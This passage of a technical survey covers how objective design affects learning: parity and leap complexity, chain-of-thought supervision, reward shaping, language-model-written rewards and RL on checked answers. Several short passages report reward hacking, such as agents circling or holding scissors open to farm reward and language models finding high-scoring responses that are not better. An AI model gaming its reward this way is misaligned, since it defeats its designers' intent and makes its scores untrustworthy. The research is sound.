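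Both functions depend on the same four of the d bits. In the first, no smaller group of bits correlates with the target, so training has to find all four together. In the second, the term z_1 gives a strong signal for the first bit. Once the network has learned that bit, the term z_1z_2 makes the second bit easy to detect, and so on.

The leap complexity of a target measures the largest jump of this kind. It is the largest number of new bits that any one product introduces when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The single product has leap 4 and the staircase has leap 1. The target z_1 + z_1z_2z_3 has leap 2, because its second term introduces two new bits.

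Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, apart from logarithmic factors, a standard network needs about

d^max(L−1, 1)

steps of stochastic gradient descent, where L is the leap and the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows. With 100 input bits and constants ignored, that is about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the single product. The staircase has the longer description, since one must also specify the order of its four bits. That adds about 5 bits to the 22 needed to pick them from 100.

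Adding even one intermediate term to the target can greatly shorten training. For a product of eight bits out of 100, the formula gives 10^14 steps. Adding the product of the first four of those bits reduces this to 10^6. Rewarding simpler logic functions in Avida has a similar effect. In both cases, however, the designer has changed the objective. A network that learns the staircase outputs the whole sum, but the designer may have wanted only the last term.

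Abbe and colleagues trained a network on 100 input bits to learn a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned one product after another, and the error dropped each time, with plateaus in between. Their proof covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on normally distributed inputs, for a certain class of targets. For bits, the general claim remains a conjecture, and it excludes some exceptional combinations of weights on the products.

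### Supervising the intermediate steps

A designer can also keep the same final answer but train the network on the intermediate steps towards it. Kim and Suzuki (2024) did this in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, using a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They broke the parity of k bits into steps that combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one bit remains. The loss counted the errors in all k − 1 results instead of only the last.

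They proved that one gradient step is enough to learn any such parity with teacher forcing, which feeds the correct earlier results to the network during training. The number of examples only has to grow slightly faster than the square of the input length. At each intermediate step, the network needs to find two earlier values whose product is the required result. For a parity of 32 bits out of 64, there are at most 4,371 possible pairs at any step, compared with about 1.8 × 10^18 subsets of 32 bits.

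The correct pair also stands out in the data. Multiplying its two values and the required result together gives +1 in every example. Across 100,000 examples, these products add up to 100,000, while those for an unrelated pair typically add up to within a few hundred of zero.

Kim and Suzuki tested four versions on 64-bit strings, using 100,000 examples. The results for a parity of 32 bits were:

| Training method | Intermediate results | Final answer |
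|---|---|---|
| Loss on the final answer only | not supervised | no progress |
| Loss on every step | error fell considerably | no progress |
| Loss on every step, with teacher forcing | learned | learned |
| Loss on every step, with a consistency filter | learned one level at a time | learned |

The second version failed because mistakes in early steps carried over into later ones. The filter in the last version blocked later steps until the earlier ones gave informative results. The method therefore had to stop errors from accumulating as well as supervise the steps.

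Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast with images. Each input was a set of k small pictures of a line, and the label was the parity of the number of upward-sloping lines. Networks that also received a label for each picture learned much faster than networks that received only the parity. The gap grew rapidly with k, until the parity-only networks made no progress.

Two later papers extend these results. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning the parity of all the input bits when the network computes intermediate steps, and a much weaker one when it does not. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a separate reward for each step also lets a transformer learn all the steps in one update.

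Only someone who already knows S can supply the intermediate labels for a hidden parity. In Kim and Suzuki's largest test, each example needed 31 labels instead of one. The method is more useful for tasks such as arithmetic, where people can write out the steps even though they could not list the weights of a network that does the same task.

### Flat regions without bad local minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network that fails on parity need not be stuck in a local minimum of the loss. The paper studies tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines the outputs of the nodes below it using a function that is linear in each input separately, as multiplication is. If every connection carries two numbers, such a network can represent any logical formula that uses each input once, including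 parity.

A setting of the weights has minimum norm if no other setting computes the same function with a smaller sum of squared weights. The main theorem is that, for any target the network can represent, every local minimum with minimum norm is a global minimum with zero loss. If training starts at minimum norm and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, it stays at minimum norm. Even without this condition, every setting that isn't a global minimum has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises.

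Parities remain hard for gradient descent in these networks, by Kearns's argument. Furman and colleagues suggest that the cause is saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads down. In their example, the network has to learn the parity of all n bits, and every weight starts at ½. It then gives equal weight to both answers for every input. At a small distance r from this point, the loss can fall by at most

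C × r^(n/2 + 1)

where C does not depend on r. With 4 bits, reducing r by a factor of ten reduces the possible improvement by a factor of 1,000. With 32 bits, it reduces it by a factor of 10^17.

A descending path therefore exists, but its first part is almost perfectly flat. The parity example shows that such saddles exist, but not how often training passes near them or how long it stays there. The results also depend on the tree structure and the squared loss, and Furman and colleagues show that bad local minima can appear when their assumptions fail.

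### Short rules that no efficient method can learn

Parity is hard for methods that rely on averages. Gaussian elimination solves it easily if all the labels are correct, but a few wrong labels can make it fail. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, a set of 100 equations is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries, and a set of 1,000 less than once in 10^45. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a better method in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000), but its running time is only slightly less than exponential. Barak and colleagues note that several cryptographic schemes rely on the difficulty of learning sparse parities from noisy labels.

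Cryptography also provides short rules that no efficient method should be able to learn, even when all the labels are correct. A pseudorandom function is a quick-to-compute function chosen by a secret key. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage, even if the tester chooses the inputs. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

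No efficient method, whether gradient descent, evolutionary search or algebra, can learn a pseudorandom function, because no efficient test can tell its outputs from coin flips. A learner trained on some of the outputs would provide such a test if it predicted the rest with noticeably better accuracy than the 50% it would get on coin flips. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues apply this argument to neural networks, which can represent any efficiently computable function at a reasonable size. If gradient descent always found the best weights, it could learn all such functions, including those that cryptography requires to be unlearnable.

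The examples contain enough information to identify the key, since about 200 one-bit outputs almost certainly match only one 128-bit key. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. The full table of outputs has a very short description, but no efficient compressor could find it.

Including intermediate steps in the training examples would make pseudorandom functions learnable too. According to *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), any efficiently computable function with a yes-or-no output becomes efficiently learnable if the examples include a sufficiently detailed record of the computation. For a pseudorandom function, such a record would reveal the key.

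## Sparse, per-step and shaped rewards in reinforcement learning

A task can be easy to learn with one reward and practically impossible with another, even if each reward takes only one line of code. A sparse reward is zero except when the agent completes the task, so the agent has nothing to learn from until it completes the task by chance. A reward of −1 for every step is just as short and has the same best policy, but some learners make progress with it from the first step. In this section, success means first reaching the goal and then learning a policy that reaches it reliably.

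### Twenty correct actions in a row

Suppose an agent must take 20 correct actions in a row to reach a goal. It chooses between two actions at each step, and any error returns it to the start. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward.

Before it has seen a reward, the agent has no reason to prefer either action, so assume that it picks at random. Let E_k be the average number of steps it needs to get k actions right in a row. To get k + 1 right, it must first get k right and take one more step, and half the time it then has to start again. This gives

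E_(k+1) = 2 × (E_k + 1)

The average is 2 steps for one correct action, 6 for two, 14 for three and about 2.1 million (2^21 − 2) for 20.

After reaching the goal once, the agent still has most of the route to learn. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. In its simplest form, it replaces the entry for the action just taken with the reward received plus the highest entry for the next state. The first visit to the goal therefore changes only the entry for the 20th action. The agent must then get 19 actions right by chance before it can learn the 19th, and so on back to the start. Learning the whole route takes about 4.2 million steps on average.

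A policy for this task is a choice of action at each of the 20 positions, so there are 1,048,576 policies, only one of which reaches the goal. The total reward is a needle function over policies, even though the reward function is a single line of code.

### A penalty for every step

A per-step reward gives the agent −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, instead of a reward at the goal. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number slightly below 1, then for an agent that reaches the goal after T steps, the sparse reward is worth γ^(T−1) and the penalties total −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). The second quantity is a constant plus a positive multiple of the first, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

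If a Q-learner's table starts at zero, the sparse reward leaves every entry at zero until the first success. With the per-step penalty, an action's entry falls to −1 or lower as soon as the agent tries it. Untried actions still have entries of zero, so an agent that always picks the highest entry tries them next.

For the 20-action task, one can calculate the maximum number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal, leaving out the discount γ. A correct action with m steps left to the goal, counting itself, has a true value of −m, and these values add up to −210. An error costs one step and puts the agent 20 steps from the goal, so each of the 20 possible errors has a true value of −21, for a total of −420. The entries never fall below these true values, and each step lowers their sum by one on average, so the agent must reach the goal within about 630 steps. A small correction for errors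 made at the start raises the limit to 650.

Koenig and Simmons (1993) proved general versions of both results in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. With a reward only at the goal and a value table initialized to zero, the expected number of steps to the first success can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty for every step, the expected number is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of state-action pairs. If no two actions in a state have the same result, that bound is at most on the order of n³ for n states.

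The polynomial bound assumes that each action always has the same result, that the goal is reachable from every state, and that the agent recognises each state and keeps a separate entry for each action there. If the agent in the example could not tell one position from another, penalties would not help it find the route. A neural network does not keep separate entries, because an update for one state changes its estimates for others. The bound therefore does not apply to the networks that most researchers now train.

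Koenig and Simmons also showed that the sparse reward becomes tractable if the table starts with high values instead of zeros. An untried action then looks better than one the agent has tried without reaching the goal. Tractability therefore depends on how the reward compares with the learner's initial estimates, which are not part of the reward's code.

An evolutionary algorithm that scores whole policies gains nothing from the penalty. If each trial lasts up to 1,000 steps, every policy that fails scores −1,000, whether it makes its first error at the first action or the last, so the objective is still a needle function over policies. The Q-learner benefits from the penalty because it learns from each step separately.

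### Adding rewards for progress

A shaped reward adds terms that score progress towards completing the task. In the example, the obvious choice, a bonus of 1 for each correct action, can change the best policy. An agent that repeatedly gets 19 actions right and then makes an error can collect 950 bonuses in 1,000 steps, while one that goes straight to the goal collects only 20 bonuses and the final reward. If the final reward is less than 930, the agent does better by never finishing.

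*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that measures how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the additional reward

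γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a path of T steps from state s_0 to state s_T, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the goal has a potential of zero, a path that ends there gains −Φ(s_0), whichever states it passed through. For a path that never ends, the last term shrinks towards zero and the sum is the same. Every policy's total from a given start changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

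In the 20-action example, the potential could be minus the number of correct actions still needed, with no discount. A correct action then adds 1 point, and an error after k correct actions subtracts k points. An agent that repeatedly gets 19 actions right and then makes an error loses its 19 points each time. Any path from the start to the goal gains 20 points in total.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that only additions of this form are safe if the designer knows nothing about the environment or the original reward. Any other bonus that depends on the states and the action changes the best policy for some environment and reward. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

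Combining this potential with the penalty of −1 per step makes the example very easy. A correct action now brings −1 + 1 = 0, so its table entry stays at zero. An error brings a negative reward, so the agent never repeats it. At worst, the agent makes one error at each position and has to retrace its steps each time.

| Correct actions needed | Reward only at the goal (average steps) | −1 per step (most steps) | −1 per step plus potential (most steps) |
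|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 175 | 65 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million | 650 | 230 |
| 30 | about 2.1 billion | 1,425 | 495 |

This potential is ideal because it equals the best total penalty the agent can achieve from each state. For most tasks, a designer can't know that number without solving the task, so they have to use an estimate, such as one based on the straight-line distance to the goal. A poor estimate leaves the best policy unchanged but may send the agent the wrong way for a long time. In a maze where the route goes around a wall, for example, the agent must first move away from the goal, but the straight-line estimate favors moving toward it.

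In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping behaves exactly like one without shaping whose initial Q-values are raised by the potential of each state. A constant penalty per step is a special case. Suppose γ is 0.99, the reward at the goal is 99, and the potential is 0 at the goal and 100 in every other state. An ordinary step then brings 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, and the last step brings 99 − 100 = −1. A learner that starts at zero and receives −1 for every step is therefore equivalent to one that starts at 100 and receives only the reward of 99 at the goal. The second learner initially values every untried action slightly above the reward for reaching the goal.

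Potential-based shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so it also doesn't help a search that compares policies only by their totals. Rewarding simpler functions did help in Lenski and colleagues' experiments with digital organisms, because it changed the ranking of programs.

### Rewards that make the right action stand out

Many reward functions share the same best policy, so Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) asked in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* which of them lets an agent learn that policy fastest. They proposed choosing rewards with a large action gap (the difference in value between the best action and the next best) and a short horizon, so that the agent can choose correctly without looking far ahead.

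The 20-action task does badly on both criteria with a sparse reward. If γ is 0.9, the correct first action is worth 0.9^19, or about 0.135. An error there delays the goal by one step and is worth about 0.122, a gap of only 0.013. At the last position the gap is 0.88, so the agent gets its clearest guidance at the end of the task.

Sowerby and colleagues used linear programming to find rewards that meet the two criteria. In small environments where the agent could store a value for every state and action, Q-learning learned faster with these rewards. The experiments also supported three rules of thumb. Penalising every step works better than rewarding the goal. Rewards for subgoals should increase as the agent gets closer to the goal. A reward that is non-zero in every state helps only if the designer chooses it carefully.

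*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used neural networks and real robots to compare a reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal with dense rewards, which give detailed feedback at every step. The constant penalty led to better policies, which sometimes scored higher even on the dense rewards' performance measures. Four kinds of robot learned policies that used camera images from scratch in two to three hours.

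These results depended on how often the untrained policy reached the goal. Vasan and colleagues found that this goal-hit rate was a reliable early sign of whether learning would succeed. If the robot sometimes reaches the goal by accident, it can learn which actions shorten the trip. The penalty then expresses exactly what the designer wants, whereas a dense reward may encourage something slightly different, such as staying close to the target. But if the robot never reaches the goal, all its attempts last equally long and bring the same total penalty, which gives it no information about which actions are better.

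### Training on a distance and then on the goal

A designer can also start training with a helpful but inexact reward and then switch to the exact one. *AlphaCNOT* (Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to quantum circuits. A CNOT gate flips one quantum bit, or qubit, depending on the state of another, and is more prone to error than single-qubit gates. Engineers therefore want to use as few CNOT gates as possible for a given operation.

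A circuit of CNOT gates on n qubits corresponds to an n × n table of zeros and ones. Each gate adds one row of the table to another, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The agent has to turn the given table into the identity table, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Reversing its moves gives a circuit for the original operation. The agent chooses moves using neural networks and a tree search that looks several moves ahead.

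The sparse reward is 1 for the identity table and 0 for any other. Cossio and colleagues argue that an untrained agent would never earn it, although their main comparisons do not include an agent trained on the sparse reward alone. The number of possible tables supports their argument for large circuits but not for small ones. A four-qubit circuit can produce only 20,160 tables, so random moves would reach the identity after roughly 20,000 steps, but an eight-qubit circuit can produce about 5 × 10^18.

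They therefore started with a reward based on the number of entries that differ from the identity table. This gives the agent feedback on every move but may teach it to reduce the number of wrong entries with every move, even when a shorter solution would first increase that number. In the mixed version, the agent trained on this reward for the first half of its steps and on the sparse reward for the second half. The table shows the average number of gates for the same 100 random circuits, first with one attempt per circuit and then with the best of 100 attempts.

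| Qubits | Distance only, one attempt | Mixed, one attempt | Distance only, best of 100 | Mixed, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.32 | 5.29 | 5.32 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 8.42 | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.06 |
| 6 | 12.07 | 11.50 | 11.38 | 10.97 |
| 7 | 16.79 | 16.15 | 15.49 | 14.99 |
| 8 | 23.28 | 23.05 | 20.11 | 20.62 |

With one attempt, the mixed reward was better at every size, by about 1 to 5 per cent. With 100 attempts, it was better up to seven qubits but slightly worse at eight. For six qubits, an exact solver uses 10.64 gates on average, so the best result with the mixed reward was within about 3 per cent of the optimum.

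For hardware where only certain pairs of qubits can interact, the switch came after 80 per cent of the training, and the circuits then became 9 to 15 per cent shorter on average. Cossio and colleagues trained only mixed versions for this hardware, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the new reward.

The designer can also keep the reward sparse throughout and make the first tasks easier. Cossio and colleagues describe an earlier system by Kremer and colleagues (2024) that learned the same kind of task this way, starting with circuits that need only a few gates. Such a curriculum makes early success more likely, but the designer has to decide which tasks are easy and when to introduce harder ones.

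### Several sensible rewards for one task

The choice between reasonable one-line rewards can matter a lot. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, compared seven rewards, four for a puzzle called Connector and three for a battle game. In their version of Connector, ten agents on a 10 × 10 grid must each draw a path to their own target without crossing the others' paths. The agents shared one network and learned with PPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning methods.

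| Reward in Connector | What each agent receives |
|---|---|
| Dense | 1 on reaching its target, −0.03 for each step before that |
| Negative distance | minus its distance to the target, at every step |
| On connection | 1 on reaching its target |
| Sparse | 1 when all ten agents have reached their targets |

All four descriptions are about equally short, but the rewards occur at very different rates early in training. Suppose each agent reaches its target in 30 per cent of the early games, independently of the others. The third reward then occurs about three times per game, and the fourth about once in 170,000 games.

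In both tasks, the best and worst rewards led to very different win rates. Osman and colleagues compared this spread with the results of their contrastive method, which uses no reward and instead gives the agents a description of the goal, such as a distance of zero to the target. The method treats states that the agents reached later in a game as if they had been the goal, so the network can learn which actions lead to which states even from a failed game. With this method, changing the goal description made much less difference than changing the reward had made for PPO.

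Several of the goal descriptions, however, included a distance to the target, which gives guidance much as a shaped reward does. A coarser description, the share of agents that had reached their targets, also worked fairly well. A goal can therefore be short and vague if the learner can extract information from failures.

Osman and colleagues also kept the reward the same while making Connector larger. PPO used the dense reward throughout.

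| Grid | Agents | PPO with the dense reward | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 3 | about 91% of games won | about 91% |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 39.3% | 46.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 23 | 0.6% | 10.7% |

The reward code is the same length in every row, but PPO's win rate falls from 91 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A larger grid has longer routes and more agents to coordinate, which changes the objective over policies even though the designer has written nothing new.

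Shaping may be unnecessary on simpler tasks. In a set of grid-world rooms, PPO did as well in the end with only a reward of 1 at the goal as it did with that reward plus small penalties for each step and wall collision.

### Rewards written by language models

Robotics researchers now often use a language model to write the reward. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one to generate several versions of the reward code, trains a policy with each, and returns the results to the model so that it can improve the best version. This is in effect a search over reward specifications in which every evaluation is a full training run.

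*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) extended Eureka by having a model watch videos of the trained policies and diagnose what went wrong. The paper compared rewards from four sources on 12 simulated tabletop tasks, such as placing objects and plugging in a charger, with the same learning algorithm and number of simulated steps.

| Reward | Average success rate |
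|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 for success, 0 otherwise | 17% |
| Dense, written by the benchmark's developers | 74% |
| Eureka | 87% |
| Reward Design Agent | 90% |

The shortest reward did by far the worst here, but adding more terms did not guarantee success. On four harder tasks, a humanoid robot trained with the developers' dense rewards succeeded only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent with the Reward Design Agent's rewards. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball made the robot less likely to try to throw it. In a package-pushing task, the robot left the package just short of its destination even though the generated reward had 12 weighted terms.

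Choosing among many candidate rewards was as important as writing them. On two of the tasks, success rose from 20 per cent with one candidate per round to 51 per cent with two and 100 per cent with eight. A model that could predict from the code which reward would work would need fewer training runs. A full search took 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task.

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the rewards generated by Eureka and a later method, URDP, failed on 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. It counted a reward as giving no useful signal if both the total reward and the success rate stayed near zero during training, and as exploited if the agent earned a high reward while failing the task.

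| Method | No useful signal | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

At Eureka's rates, the agent would learn nothing from three or four rewards in a batch of 16 and would exploit one or two others. Yang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so other researchers should repeat the count before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

The two main examples show why a plausible reward term can be harmful. In a task where two hands lift a pot, the language model added the pot's lifting speed to the reward. This speed changes at every moment but poorly indicates whether the grasp is working, and training collapsed. Removing the term made the reward shorter and the task learnable. In a scissors-opening task, the model rewarded the opening itself, and the agent collected reward indefinitely by holding the scissors slightly open.

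Yang and colleagues tried to identify such terms before training. They varied the weights of reward terms in 14 tasks, trained policies with them, and built a graph of which terms affected success. A language model then used this graph to write rewards for six new tasks, and those rewards produced an average success rate of 85 per cent without revision. When the model inferred the graph from the task description instead, the rate fell to 9 per cent. The model could write the code in both cases, but it needed evidence from earlier training runs to choose the right terms.

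A search over rewards can suffer from sparse feedback, just as a search over policies can. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, note that on complex control tasks, the first rewards a language model writes often lead to success rates near zero, so the scores don't show which reward is closest to working. Their system organises the attempts as a tree and has the model revise them in different ways, such as changing the weights or combining terms from successful rewards. It also asks the model to estimate how likely each reward is to produce an expert policy. These estimates guide the search early on and count for less later, when the measured scores are more informative.

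### Judging a reward before training

The length of a reward's code predicts very little about these results. In the 20-action task, the first success took more than 3,000 times as long with one short reward as with another of the same length. Longer rewards worked clearly better than the sparse one on the tabletop tasks, but a shorter reward was better for lifting the pot. In Connector, the same reward worked well on a smaller grid but failed almost completely on a larger one.

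A short trial with the untrained policy is more useful. In 10,000 random steps, an agent that needs five correct actions in a row reaches the goal about 160 times, so a sparse reward is enough. An agent that needs 20 in a row has about a 0.5 per cent chance of reaching it even once. In the second case, the designer can add shaping, start with easier tasks or choose a learner that explores more systematically before starting a long training run.

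It is better to judge a reward by whether the learner's first updates make good actions look better than bad ones or, failing that, lead it to try something new, than by how often the reward is non-zero or varies. The constant penalty of −1 per step is never zero, but it helps a learner that starts with a table of zeros and does nothing for an evolutionary search over whole policies. The pot's lifting speed varies constantly, yet it misled the agent. Even a reward that passes the better test may train the wrong behaviour, as happened to the agent with the scissors, which had a strong signal from the beginning.

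## Scoring rules for training language models and for program search

A language model can learn to solve hard mathematics problems from a one-line check, such as "the final answer matches the answer key", but only if it already solves some of them occasionally. Such training succeeds if the model answers new problems correctly, whereas program search, in which a language model edits programs to raise a score, succeeds if it finds one very good program.

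### Training on an automatic check

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers can then improve it by reinforcement learning, with the model as the policy and its response as the action. The model writes several responses to each problem. A program extracts the final answer from each one, compares it with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it runs the model's code on a set of tests instead.

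The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a well-known case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each response with the others to the same problem. If r_i is the reward of response i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per problem. If four are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26.

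The reward for the first version of the model gave equal weight to two things, a correct answer and putting the reasoning between set markers. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The reward did not score the quality of the reasoning, but the responses grew longer and included more rechecking of earlier steps.

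This reward is short only if we don't count the answer key, which must contain an answer for every problem or a set of tests for every programming task. The starting model also mattered. It had 671 billion weights and had learned from a large amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek credits this training for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions, from which the check could select.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to score responses, for reasoning tasks. Its reason was that, in large-scale training, language models tend to find responses that score highly without being better. Retraining the reward model to correct this would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process.

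DeepSeek had no rule for scoring helpfulness, so it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to the same problem. It also had no reliable rule for judging writing.

DeepSeek also added a reward term that did not make training easier. The first version of the model often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the new term rewarded the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek kept the term because people found the output easier to read.

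### When every attempt gets the same score

GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which all attempts get the same reward, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mix of successes and failures is

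1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate, p | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 72.4% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 81.5% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 87.5% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 72.4% |

With the same line of code checking the responses, a model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time has to write about 1,000 responses for each group of 16 that contains both successes and failures. If it succeeds one time in a million, it has to write about a million.

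The average success rate over a set of problems can hide this. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts may have a 50 per cent chance on every problem, or it may always solve half of the problems and never solve the others. Nearly every group of 16 attempts is useful in the first case, and none is in the second.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the check makes no mistakes. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups so that they don't dilute each update, but this does not recover the computing time spent on them.

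Another remedy is to start with easier problems. In *VERIFY-RL*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to differentiate formulas, using the rules of calculus to break hard problems into easier ones. For example, differentiating sin(cos(x²)) requires the derivative of cos(x²), so the training set included that problem. The basic reward was 1 for a correct derivative plus 0.1 for the right format. A longer version added bonuses for naming the right calculus rule, using the solution of the easier problem and getting intermediate steps right.

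| Training of a model with 1.5 billion weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0% |
| Longer reward, easy problems first | 79.6% |
| Basic reward, easy problems first | 78.6% |
| Longer reward, random order | 70.2% |
| Longer reward, hard problems first | 64.8% |

The added terms gained 1.0 point, which is one problem on the 100-problem test and could easily be due to chance. Changing from a random order to an easy-to-hard one gained 9.4 points.

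The extra terms may have done so little because the model already solved 32 per cent of the hardest problems before training. At that success rate, the formula gives a 78 per cent chance that the four attempts Qasim and colleagues used per problem include both successes and failures, so the basic reward already provided plenty to learn from. The experiment therefore does not show that extra terms are useless when the model almost never succeeds.

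### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Rewards that can take any value have a similar problem if they hardly differ between the responses a model is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by the reward variance, the average squared difference between a response's reward and the mean reward. If a response earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.001 when p is 0.1 per cent.

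They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is that of the starting model, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer, and the actual time may grow by more. The same limit applies to the true reward, the quality that the developers really want to improve.

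Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of responses that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three responses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 ranks them the same way as one that scores them 0.499, 0.5 and 0.501, but the variance of its scores is 160,000 times as large. A single line of code turns the first set of scores into the second, so the two rewards have almost the same description length.

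Razin and colleagues tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion weights, using an existing reward model to stand in for human preferences. They trained five more reward models on different mixtures of data. They made another reward by compressing the true reward without changing its rankings, which gave it perfect accuracy and small gaps. The table shows four of the seven rewards, all normalised to the same scale.

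| Reward used for training | Pairs of the model's own responses ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own responses | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Learned from other responses | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 100% | 0.111 |

Training with the small-gap reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

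After one pass, the correlation between a reward's variance and the improvement in the true reward was 0.83. For an average of variance and accuracy, it was 0.94. Both figures come from only a few rewards.

The variance of a reward model's scores predicts how fast a language model will learn, but not whether it will learn the right thing. In tests with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between language models, because the variance depends on which responses a language model is likely to write. A developer therefore cannot identify the best reward from its code, size or accuracy alone.

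### How accurate a check has to be

A very short check can be too strict. Comparing text character by character rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers mathematically identical to the reference. On general-science questions, rule-based checkers accepted 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers.

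Such rejections make early rewards even rarer. If the model answers correctly 0.1 per cent of the time and the checker recognises 35 per cent of correct answers, the chance that a group of 16 answers includes both accepted and rejected ones falls from 1.6 to 0.6 per cent. A longer check can help. One system used a small language model to re-examine only the answers the rule had rejected, which raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 per cent longer.

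Models can tolerate many errors if the errors are random. Suppose a check accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong answer by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If J is positive, the errors weaken the signal but don't change its direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, so J was 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 per cent.

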